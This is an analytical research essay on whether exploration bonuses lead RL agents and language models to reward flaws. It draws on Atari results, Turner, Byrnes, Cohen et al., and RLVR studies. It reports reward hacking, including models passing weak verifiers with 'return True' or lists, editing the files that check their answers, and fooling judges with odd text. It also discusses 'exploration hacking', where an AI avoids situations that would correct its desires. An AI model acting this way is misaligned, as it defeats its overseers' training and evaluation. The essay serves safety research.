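Papers that introduce a new bonus often also change the learning algorithm, the network and the length of training, so it is hard to tell what the bonus contributed. To isolate its effect, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* gave every agent the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Results from a single game can also mislead. The bonus-driven agents did no better than epsilon-greedy on five of six hard exploration games besides *Montezuma's Revenge*.

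Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, extended the comparison to 60 Atari games. Agents trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per method. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, well ahead of epsilon-greedy. The methods did not visibly differ on the other hard games, except on *Gravitar*, where epsilon-greedy was clearly ahead. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others.

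Scores after the first 50 million frames already show the pattern:

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| *Pitfall!* | −4 | −4 | −14 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 320 | 949 |
| *Solaris* | 2,273 | 2,347 | 1,921 |
| *Venture* | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 |

The exception is *Private Eye*, where curiosity based on a forward model averaged 12,156 points at this stage. That average comes from only five runs, so one or two lucky ones could account for it.

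Scores on the game *Venture* depend heavily on the learning algorithm. Rainbow reaches 1,460 with epsilon-greedy exploration alone, although the RND bonus had looked essential because plain PPO never scored in the tests by Burda and colleagues. One learning algorithm may therefore reach a flaw that another can't, even if neither one's exploration method changes.

Ali Taïga and colleagues checked two other explanations. They had tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might have made them too strong for easier games, but retuning them on five other games did not change the overall result. Extending training to a billion frames did not help much either. Scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* clearly benefited.

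They suggest that Rainbow already provides part of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and replays surprising events more often, so it can learn a lot from a reward it has collected only once or twice, without a bonus to bring it back. If this is right, the same mechanism should help an agent learn an exploit from a few chance visits to a flaw. An agent that needs fewer visits to learn the exploit weakens the protection.

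The bonus-driven agents took random actions too, so the comparison is between chance alone and chance plus a bonus. After the first million frames, only one action in a hundred was random. Policy churn may have produced much of the remaining exploration. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a more recent comparison built on PPO, uses a baseline that also explores a little, through an entropy term.

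There is also a theoretical reason not to expect too much from a bonus: the behaviour that earns the most bonus may be poor exploration. Viteri and colleagues prove this for several objectives besides the pseudo-counts and surprise in their alarm example. One objective rewards an agent for spreading its visits evenly over states. In a world with three states, every policy that maximises this reward moves to a random state and stays there, never taking the one action that would reveal how the world works. A flaw that the agent could reach only through that action would stay hidden, however well the agent learned to maximise its bonus.

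These results don't show how often bonuses lead agents to flaws, because the Atari benchmarks measured scores and not how many states agents visited. An agent with a bonus might visit twice as many states as one without, and so be more likely to come across a rare flaw, but earn the same score because the extra states contain no points. The scores do suggest that in most Atari games, chance is enough to find the rewards that current agents can learn to collect. Agents without a bonus could therefore also reach flaws close to those rewards.

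## Does directed exploration remove the protection?

The argument that a novelty bonus removes the protection rests on five premises:

1. Reward changes an agent only through the states it visits.
2. Undirected exploration leaves serious reward flaws unvisited.
3. A novelty bonus leads the agent to those flaws.
4. If a visited flaw pays, training reinforces the behaviour that reached it.
5. Nothing removes that reward between the visit and the update.

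If all five premises held for every flaw, an exploration bonus would eventually lead agents to exploit every hidden flaw. In practice, each premise holds only for some agents and some flaws, so how far the argument applies depends on the exceptions.

### Reward that acts without a visit

The update formula in PPO and similar methods uses rewards only from states the agent has visited. Generalisation can change what the agent does in an unvisited room, but that change isn't based on the reward there.

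Other kinds of agent can get that information without a visit. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions, including the reward, and uses these predictions to plan. If coins have always been worth a point each and the agent can see a room full of coins through a window, it may plan a route there before it has been inside. It would still miss a coding error that left no visible trace. Before a language model receives its first reward, it may have been trained on text that describes ways to cheat on a test.

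A flaw that training never reached can still be harmful later, because a model-free algorithm can also produce an agent that adapts to new rewards after training ends. Suppose a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, trains on a choice between two levers. Only one lever gives a reward, and which one it is changes from time to time. If the network receives its past rewards as input, it can learn to switch levers after about five failures and keep doing so with its weights frozen. An agent like this could enter the faulty side room for the first time after training, collect some points and stay for the rest of the episode.

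### Turner's argument that agents will not try everything

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents mostly won't make reward their goal. In one example, a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that issues reward. Each press strengthens whatever in the network recognises rubbish and carries it to the bin. Later the robot works out that the button is the source of reward. Turner sees no reason for it to then seize the button, because training never reinforced an interest in it. He therefore describes reward as a reinforcement schedule, which determines what training strengthens and when, rather than as a statement of what the agent will want.

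Turner's argument about exploration concerns value iteration, a textbook method that keeps a table of the estimated return from every state and repeatedly passes each estimate back to neighbouring states. After enough rounds, a large reward anywhere raises the estimate in every state from which the agent could reach it. In Turner's hypothetical example, cocaine on the other side of the world is extremely rewarding, so value iteration would send the agent there to take it.

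Proofs that such methods find the best policy assume that the calculation includes the reward in every state. Turner replies that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so real agents will not explore that way. They may never discover what happens when they press their own reward button, in which case the proofs do not apply to them.

Turner also considers an agent that accidentally presses the button early in training. He does not dispute that the update would make another press more likely. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing would do to it, much as parents keep cocaine out of a crib. In giving this advice, he concedes that training reinforces a rewarding flaw once the agent visits it. The protection in his account comes from the agent not visiting the flaw. A novelty bonus works against his advice because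 it rewards the agent for trying a button it has never pressed.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In 2025, he wrote that he had overlooked pretraining. Pretraining gives a language model information about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so early updates can reinforce reasoning about reward that a robot trained from scratch would not produce. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

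Turner also stressed that the essay was about agents that want the reward signal itself, not agents that find unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. He agrees that such solutions are common in current models. Most of the reward flaws in games lead to this kind of solution. An agent can circle the lagoon in CoastRunners forever without any concept of reward, so his argument doesn't imply that it would avoid the lagoon.

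### Replies to Turner

The most direct reply is that training selects for reward. A capable system that chooses actions for the reward they will bring should outperform one that tries to complete the task, at least where the two aims call for different actions, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success itself. His critics consider this weak evidence because human brains do much more than learn from reward.

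A second reply, more important for exploration, is that reward and task completion differ slightly almost everywhere unless designers take extraordinary care. An agent can therefore learn to favour reward over the task without visiting any unusual state. For example, an agent trained on human ratings can nearly always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like.

This reply also weakens the premise that undirected exploration leaves the serious flaws unvisited. Many flaws lie on or near the path that ordinary training takes, and agents without a novelty bonus found several of the best-known exploits. A bonus matters most for flaws that are far from that path and have no rewards leading to them.

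Reward flaws in states that agents seldom visit may be worse on average than flaws elsewhere. Designers watch what their agents usually do and fix what they notice, so a large flaw is more likely to survive in those states. This is plausible, but no one has measured it.

### Agents that avoid a reward on purpose

The argument that a novelty bonus leads the agent to the flaw assumes that the agent does not resist. Byrnes (2025) calls such resistance "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. An AI could similarly avoid a situation because it predicts that the reward there would change what it wants.

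Byrnes has in mind a future AI with two learning algorithms that run continuously. One learns how the world works. The other uses reward to update the AI's desires, so that over time they match the reward function more closely, including its flaws. If the AI never enters a situation, the second algorithm gets no data from it.

Byrnes expects capable systems to avoid many such changes by default, because an agent with goals for the distant future will usually achieve more of them by keeping them. His example is a man halfway through a disarmament project who refuses a drug that would leave him content with the world as it is. He does not regard this as inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their own desires, or at least approve of them afterwards.

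Turner discusses a case similar to the maze with the faulty side room. An agent has always earned 1 point for each raspberry, and it can now enter a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 points. If the agent understands its own training, it can predict that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries. It could then reduce its chance of entering the maze to zero, and no update would ever push it toward blueberries.

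A critic objected that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the 100 points and would seek them out. The critic was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a model-based game-playing algorithm, would do this. A defender of Turner replied that such agents choose actions using learned estimates of value, which need not match the reward that the model predicts. They disagree about whether the agent acts on the reward it expects or on preferences it has already learned.

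A novelty bonus would make this kind of avoidance harder to sustain. The agent may earn a bonus for each new corridor on the way to the blueberry, and training in earlier mazes will have reinforced the habit of entering new corridors. Byrnes remarks that a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse but does not work out why.

Deliberate avoidance requires self-knowledge and foresight that the Atari agents did not have, so it could not have protected them. It can also be bad for the designer, because, as Byrnes points out, an AI with bad desires can use the same method to avoid situations that would correct those desires. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt calls something similar "exploration hacking". A bonus that forces such an agent into the situations it avoids could help the designer.

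### A theorem about agents that must try everything

Some agents must do what Turner says real agents will not. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents with a strong guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward must approach the best still possible from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

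Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent explores enough to be asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Roughly, an event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. They apply the theorem mainly to the agent's own destruction. The agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, and they count losing that ability as incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world normally has it.

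The proof starts from a sequence of actions that the agent has tried only a limited number of times, say seven. Another computable environment fits everything the agent has seen so far, but gives maximum reward forever after the eighth attempt. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to make the eighth attempt, and the same reasoning then applies to the ninth. The agent therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the event, the event eventually happens.

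The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximum reward forever. Without this assumption, an agent could find such a course and reasonably stop exploring. The three main asymptotically optimal agents in the literature try everything even if the assumption fails.

In the maze, the relevant event is entering the side room, which an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually do unless the entrance closes permanently. If the room gives the maximum reward at every step and the agent can stay there, the maze contains a heaven and the theorem no longer applies. The result then follows from the definition of asymptotic optimality alone. The agent's return must approach the best possible, so the agent must end up collecting the room's reward as long as the room is close enough for that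 reward to be the best available.

The theorem gives no time bound, and it concerns a single uninterrupted lifetime of unlimited length, whereas a training run has a limited number of episodes. It also does not cover the usual exploration methods. Random exploration at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, can miss features that appear only at exponentially growing intervals. Upper-confidence-bound methods, which are closely related to count bonuses, have no obvious extension to environments this general.

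### Why Turner and the theorem are compatible

Turner agrees with Cohen and colleagues about what happens to an agent that tries everything in a dangerous world. Turner concludes that real agents will not try everything, and it follows from Cohen and colleagues' theorem that such agents cannot be asymptotically optimal. Turner's claim does not rule out agents that explore broadly, and the theorem does not show that anyone will build an asymptotically optimal agent.

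Cohen and colleagues even describe an ideal agent that behaves as Turner expects. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, may at some point decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In a simplified example, a safe action always gives half a point. A risky action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 point from then on, or it may give nothing forever. The agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to the risky action never giving a point. Trying it once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent explores. If a try at step 100 yields nothing, the probability that the risky action will never give a point rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the risky action again.

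If the risky action were a reward flaw that opened at step 5,000, this agent would never find it. A count bonus would not change much. With β = 1, the bonus is 1/√n, which exceeds the half point lost on each risky step only for the first three tries. An agent that simply compared the two actions would soon stop trying the risky one, with or without the bonus. Practical bonuses therefore make an agent search more widely, but they don't make it try everything.

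Turner's reason for expecting limited exploration is also weaker in a simulator. Trying everything would destroy a factory robot, but an Atari agent that dies starts again. Cohen and colleagues criticise research that assumes every mistake is reversible, because the assumption fails in the real world, but it holds fairly well in simulators with resets, where most agents with novelty bonuses train. The agent survives its experiments there and can carry any exploits it learned into the real world.

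Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent, Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero over time. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, provided that it does not have to plan ever further ahead.

A human mentor might never perform a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, even if the mentor doesn't recognise the danger. This gives the same protection as a narrow search, except that the sequence goes untried because of the mentor's habits rather than by chance. The protection is also incomplete, because Mentee maximises expected reward whenever it acts for itself. If its model of the world came to predict the 1,000 points in the side room, nothing in the design would stop it from going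 in.

### From the bonus to the flaw

The bonus for a state fades with visits, while the flaw goes on paying. An agent can therefore arrive because of the bonus and stay because of the flaw. With a count bonus of β/√n and a flaw that pays r points per visit, the flaw becomes the larger of the two once

$$n > \left(\frac{\beta}{r}\right)^2$$

With β = 1, a flaw that pays 0.1 points exceeds the bonus after 100 visits. The faulty side room pays 1,000 points per step, so it exceeds the bonus immediately.

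The bonus also fades in the passage that leads to the room, but by then the agent no longer needs it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000 points that is 30 steps away is worth about 740 at the start of the passage. Once its value estimates reflect this, the agent walks down the passage to collect the reward, and turning the bonus off would not stop the exploit.

If the flaw gives reward only rarely, the novelty bonus can fade before the agent finds that reward. Suppose an agent could get 0.01 points per step elsewhere and receives a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to the room. The bonus stays above 0.01 until the 10,000th visit. If the room gives the reward on one visit in 1,000, the agent will almost certainly have collected it by then. If it does so on one visit in 100,000, the chance is only about 10 per cent, and the agent will probably stop visiting first.

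Training reinforces a flaw only if it also yields more reward than the agent would otherwise get. Suppose the agent usually earns 8 points from a certain junction, and turning toward a small flaw earns 5 in total. The advantage is then −3, and the update makes the turn less likely. A novelty bonus of 4 would raise the total to 9 and reverse the update, but once the bonus fell below 3, training would steer the agent away again. Training therefore doesn't reinforce every flaw that yields reward, and a small flaw can attract an agent for a while without becoming a lasting exploit.

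Some methods could speed up the handover. MIT CSAIL's *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* describes an algorithm that lowers an agent's curiosity when the task supplies plenty of reward, which should stop curiosity from distracting an agent that already has good guidance. But an algorithm that measures only the amount of reward cannot distinguish a flaw from good guidance. If the agent entered the side room and collected a large number of points, the algorithm could lower its curiosity, leaving it with less incentive to look for anything else.

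### Whether a taste for novelty lasts

An exploration bonus might change only the training data, by leading the agent to states where the ordinary reward then shapes its policy. Or it might also train the agent to seek unfamiliar states, a habit that could persist after the designer removes the bonus.

Go-Explore's original search phase trains no network, so it changes only the data. By contrast, when PPO trains on an RND bonus, the bonus is part of the advantage, so the updates directly reinforce actions that led somewhere new.

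Whether this leaves a general habit probably depends on what the policy can detect. A policy that receives only the current screen cannot tell whether the screen is new, because that information is in the RND predictor's error. It can learn to go through a particular door, but it will tend to unlearn this as the bonus behind the door fades. A policy with memory, trained on thousands of different mazes, could learn a broader rule, such as taking passages it has not yet taken in the current episode. That rule would keep earning a bonus as long as the mazes kept changing.

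The extrinsic reward could strengthen the same habit. If an agent reaches 1,000 points by trying unfamiliar passages, the update reinforces the turns it took. On Turner's account of reward, the update may also reinforce whatever in the network made the agent try unfamiliar passages.

The RND agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* kept interacting with dangerous objects late in training, but they were still receiving the exploration bonus, so this is not evidence that the behavior would last without it. A better test would be to freeze the policy after training and place it in new mazes with no bonus. Researchers could compare it with a second policy trained on the same recorded experience with only the extrinsic reward. If the first policy entered more unfamiliar passages than the second, the bonus would have trained a habit as well as changing the data the agent collected.

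In this test, the second policy could also learn the side-room exploit, since the 1,000 points are in the recorded experience. Changing only the data is therefore enough to remove the protection. A lasting habit of exploring would add another risk, because the agent could keep finding new flaws after training, when designers may be watching less closely.

### Between the visit and the update

The design of the training system determines whether a flaw's reward can be removed before the agent learns from it. Go-Explore leaves time for this, but PPO with a novelty bonus does not.

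Byrnes considers ways to hold back some of the updates themselves. He thinks stopping them all at a fixed time is too crude, because an agent may learn the wrong thing from the first update. He prefers to limit only certain updates in certain situations, and suggests that human compassion works partly like this. People learn what compassion is from others who are physically present, and they don't unlearn it when those others are absent. A capable enough AI might also intervene itself, for instance by changing its learning rate. The designer would then depend on the AI's existing desires being good.

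### Protection gone or protection reduced

A novelty bonus would remove the protection altogether only if the agent reached every flaw, learned from it and kept the exploit. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues supports something close to that result, but only for agents with unlimited time and a guarantee that practical systems lack. Count bonuses, RND and Go-Explore all leave some states unvisited.

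A novelty bonus reduces the protection by an amount that depends on the flaw. The chance of an exploit is the chance that the agent visits the flawed state, multiplied by the chance that training reinforces what it did there and the chance that nobody removes the reward first. A bonus mainly affects the chance of a visit. As an invented example, suppose the other two factors multiply to 50 per cent. For a flaw far from the agent's usual path, a bonus might raise the chance of a visit from 1 to 60 per cent, and so the chance of an exploit from 0.5 to 30 per cent. For a flaw near that path, the chance of a visit might rise from 95 to 99 per cent, and the chance of an exploit only from 47.5 to 49.5 per cent.

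The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion, but that conclusion is still serious for tasks with large, distant flaws, especially if the agent trains on the bonus and the extrinsic reward together.

The protection may also never have been worth relying on. Byrnes compares the pull toward flaws in the reward to a river that "wants to flow into the sea." A designer can try to hold it back, but should expect the learning algorithm to find a way around that nobody thought of. A narrow search is a weak barrier because a longer run, a better learning algorithm or a more capable agent can each bring a flaw within reach, even without a novelty bonus.

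Theory offers little reassurance either. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a proxy reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise, but they leave open whether a flawed proxy can be safe when an agent optimises it only to a limited extent. Training that never reaches the flaws is one form of limited optimisation, so its safety is also unresolved.

An unreliable protection can still prevent some harm, as it did for the standard Atari agents that never reached the treasure room. A designer who adds a bonus to a training setup that has worked well for years may lose such protection without noticing, because the reward function has not changed. But a bonus can also expose a flaw during training, when the designer can still fix it, rather than after the agent is in use.

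## Novelty bonuses in language-model training

Since 2025, researchers have adapted novelty bonuses to language models, mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a verifier checks each answer and issues the reward. Unlike an agent trained on Atari games, a language model largely generates its own states, and it starts with far more knowledge.

### What counts as new in text

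A language model's state includes all the text it has written so far, so almost every long answer is a new state, even if it differs from an earlier answer by only one comma. A count of exact past visits to a state would nearly always be zero, as it was for Atari screens, so designers again have to decide which differences matter.

A language model can produce a new state at any moment by writing something odd, whereas a game character has to travel to a new room. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, point out that several methods described as curiosity measure only how varied the model's output is, not how the environment responds. For an agent that uses tools, a reward flaw may lie in a file system or a search engine, and a bonus for unusual wording gives the agent no particular reason to look there.

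### Pretraining as a source of new behaviour

Language models normally explore by sampling, a form of undirected exploration. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short piece of text), and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists two common controls: temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and an entropy term in the training objective.

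Sampling from a pretrained model is much more effective than random noise, however. Suppose a coding task has a flaw that the line "return True" exploits. An agent typing random keyboard characters would produce those 11 characters about once in 6 × 10²¹ attempts. A pretrained model has trained on a huge number of programs containing that line, and might write it in one answer out of a thousand. In the maze with 30 choices, this would be like starting with most of the route already learned.

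Pretraining makes a behaviour likely if people have often written about it, and this effect does not fade when the model repeats the behaviour. A novelty bonus instead pushes the model away from what it has already produced. Pretraining alone may therefore be enough to find well-known tricks, while a bonus should matter more for exploits that the starting model would rarely produce.

Raising the temperature cannot always replace a bonus. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses training in which a model earns reward for agreeing with its own other answers. In that setting, an entropy bonus can change whether the model settles on a single answer, while temperature changes only how fast it does so.

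### How the bonuses work

The simplest method counts final answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the bonus

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x. The bonus is 0.5 after four such answers and 0.1 after a hundred. It comes on top of the correctness reward, so a new wrong answer earns it too. To prevent what the paper calls "bonus hacking", the update adjusts only the reasoning and leaves out the final answer. Otherwise the model could presumably collect the bonus by attaching a different number to the same reasoning.

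*Count Counts* (2025) applies a count-based bonus to a model's reasoning. It excludes irrelevant text, such as Python code in a maths task without tools, and caps the bonus so that it cannot outweigh the reward for correctness.

Other methods score novelty without counting. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) takes the 100 tokens in an answer to which a frozen copy of the starting model assigns the lowest probabilities, and averages how unlikely they are. Because that copy never changes, the raw score does not fall when the model being trained repeats an answer. The method then compares scores only among the correct answers to the same question, so an unusual answer keeps its bonus until the others become equally unusual.

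A third group of bonuses uses hidden states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One version represents each solution by its hidden states and measures the average distance to its 16 nearest neighbours among recent correct solutions. Two wordings of the same argument should have similar hidden states, so this distance comes closer to measuring novelty of meaning. Random network distillation (RND) also uses hidden states.

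Designers have learned to restrict these bonuses tightly. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard problems a reward for diversity is much easier to earn than a reward for correctness. It therefore limits the size of the diversity reward and gives it only to correct answers.

Training can also encourage variety without a novelty bonus. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, train a model on the best reward among K attempts instead of the average. An attempt then matters only if it beats the others, so the model gains little by repeating a safe answer. If the verifier is faulty, an exploit that passes where the other attempts fail would get the same credit as a real solution.

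### The explorer and the student

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* addresses a problem that does not arise in games, which is that a novelty bonus can damage a language model's general knowledge. The reward will not repair this damage because the verifier checks only a narrow skill such as mathematics, so a model could forget most of its general knowledge and still earn full reward. The paper's method therefore trains two copies of the model and gives the bonus only to the explorer, never to the student, which is the copy meant for use.

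The explorer's reward for an answer τ is

$$r_{\text{explorer}}(\tau) = r_{\text{correct}}(\tau) + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{correct}}(\tau)=+1] + r_{\text{overlong}}(\tau)$$

The first term is +1 if the verifier accepts the answer and −1 if it does not. The bracketed indicator equals 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, so only accepted answers earn the bonus. The weight λ is 0.5 in most of the experiments. The last term subtracts up to 1 point when an answer approaches the length limit. So an accepted answer gets at least 0 and a rejected one at most −1, however large λ is.

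Training became unstable when all answers could earn the bonus, because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". This closely resembles the case of the television with a channel button, since the model itself creates the novelty it is rewarded for.

The novelty score is the average of RND errors computed at three depths of the network. At each depth, the method first averages the hidden states over the whole answer, so a one-line trick in a long, ordinary solution might barely change the score.

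The student learns from the explorer's answers after a filter has removed most of them. An answer must be correct, finish within a token limit and contain no repetition loops. The researchers keep only the shortest such answer to each problem, and at most 500 answers per round. The student first imitates these answers and then trains on correctness alone. The trained student becomes the starting point for the next round's explorers.

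The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five maths benchmarks with one attempt per problem. "Standard" means DAPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4 | 61.1 | 28.0 |
| Standard | 45.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| Standard with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| Standard, four times as long | 47.3 | 63.6 | 30.9 |
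| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| Explorer and student, several rounds | 51.8 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

Adding the bonus directly to standard training slightly lowered accuracy on all three models. It also reduced general abilities, such as factual knowledge and following instructions, below the starting model's level. Separating the two roles avoided that damage and gave the best results, with the same number of training steps as the standard runs.

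The filter is important. On one benchmark with the smallest model, standard training scored 50.1 and the full one-round method scored 52.8, but the score fell to 49.8 when the student imitated unfiltered answers. The explorers could also become very erratic. With λ at 2, the explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per problem, compared with 8.5 for standard training and 7.9 for the explorer's student.

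The explorers' reasoning also tended to support their final answers less well, although this effect was mild by the last round. The verifier checked only the final answer, so it could not penalise the weaker reasoning.

### A new exploit earns both rewards

We can learn little about faulty verifiers from these experiments, because the verifier they used probably had few flaws to exploit. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. At least 99 per cent of the answers these checkers accept are correct. Language-model judges and unit tests for code more often accept wrong answers.

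The effect of a novelty bonus when the verifier is faulty has to be inferred from the reward formula. An answer that fools the verifier counts as correct, so it earns both the +1 and the bonus. Restricting the bonus to correct answers therefore excludes wrong answers only when the verifier rejects them. For example, with λ at 0.5, a new exploit with a novelty score of 0.6 would earn 1.3, while a familiar correct solution with a score of 0.2 would earn 1.1.

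That small gap matters because without the bonus there would be none. Many systems penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight β. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result: at the optimum of such training, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model. An exploit that makes up 1 per cent of accepted answers stays at 1 per cent. Putting the bonus into the same formula multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest solutions by

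$$\exp\left(\frac{\lambda\,(\nu_{\text{exploit}}-\nu_{\text{honest}})}{\beta}\right)$$

where ν is the novelty score. With the numbers above and β at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and the exploit's share rises from 1 to about 7 per cent. If the honest solution is the newer of the two, the factor works in its favour. The bonus favours whichever accepted answer is less familiar.

A bonus based on counts of final answers could favor exploits even more. If a question has one correct answer and the model has already given it, any new answer that the verifier accepts must be wrong, unless it is the same answer written differently. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a task whose answer is a string of twelve digits, each 1 or 2, and whose verifier checks only the last two. Of the 4,096 possible answers, 1,024 pass and only one is correct, so a bonus for each new passing answer would reward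 1,023 exploits and one solution.

Restricting the bonus to accepted answers reduces the danger, because a language model earns nothing extra for an answer that nearly fools the verifier. In the maze, by contrast, the agent earned a bonus for each new step along the passage to the faulty room. The language model has to fool the verifier for the first time through ordinary sampling, perhaps helped by a general habit of writing unusual answers. After that, the bonus also reinforces the exploit.

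Separating the explorer from the student would not remove the exploit either, because the filter relies on the same verifier. An exploit that passes can enter the student's training data, and the student's later training would reinforce it. Keeping the shortest accepted answer might even favor exploits, since cheating often takes fewer words than solving the problem. Catching exploits would require a check independent of the reward.

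### Faulty verifiers without a bonus

Language models already exploit faulty verifiers through ordinary sampling, but the effect of training varies a great deal between studies.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred stricter tests. The original tests sometimes accepted programs that the stricter ones rejected, and close inspection showed that about 48 per cent of those programs were wrong. These rewarded errors appeared from the first training steps and did not become more common over 400 steps. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two groups ended only 0.2 points apart.

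Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found an exploit that did grow. In their tasks, a model must give a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing which trains go east. The researchers trained one model with this verifier and an identical model with a verifier that also renamed the trains, so that a list no longer worked. The gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept widening for the first model, but stayed near zero for the second.

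Li and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. A model uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes that answer more likely on all of them, while training on questions where it earns no reward makes it less likely. They tested this by training a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems and varying on how many problems the same wrong answer earned reward. At the start, about 13 per cent of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share averaged 2.5 per cent when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem and 16 per cent when it earned reward on all 64.

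The 16 per cent figure varied widely between runs. At three times the learning rate, however, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The strategy of listing trains works on every task of its kind, while the mistakes in Zhang's study were mostly specific to one task. Li and colleagues present this difference only as a hypothesis for why studies' results differ.

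It also suggests that a bonus might do the most harm with exploits that work on few questions. Ordinary training tends to suppress these exploits, but their novelty scores would stay high because they stay rare, so a bonus might preserve them.

Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the damage from an exploit depended on how much it improved the reward, multiplied by how often the model produced it at the start. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", true accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. A novelty bonus could make the model produce initially rare exploits more often.

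Some models don't learn to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. *Countdown-Code* (2026) let models edit the files that defined and checked a number puzzle. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to cheat with only reinforcement learning, and at its peak cheated in about 60 per cent of answers. A larger model learned to cheat only after a round of supervised fine-tuning, but then reached about 96 per cent.

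Judges that are themselves language models can be easier to fool, sometimes with very strange text:

- One model in Gupta and Joshi's survey ended up answering "Thought Process:" 94 per cent of the time, because the judge accepted it.
- In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its messages with complicated code that overwhelmed the judge. An extra check on style stopped it.
- Models that trained on their own grades put non-English fragments into their stories, according to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026).
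- In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that did not deserve credit rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training.

A novelty bonus based on hidden states would probably be high for strange text like this, at least at first. Models found it without a bonus, so such exploits don't require one, though a bonus might make them appear sooner.

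### Whether a bonus changes the exploit rate

No study has compared how often language models exploit a verifier with and without a novelty bonus. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes contains no experiment with such a bonus. Adding a third group of runs to Zhang's design, with the weak tests and a bonus, could provide this comparison. The rate of rewarded errors stayed flat without a bonus, so a rise in the new group would be easy to see.

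Two experiments bear indirectly on the question, and they suggest different answers. The first suggests that a bonus may often be unnecessary. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool. One version earned an extra 0.1 points when a search run retrieved a set of articles that no other run in the same batch had retrieved. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, with 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 77, the agent trained without the bonus solved 81, and the agent trained with it solved 78.

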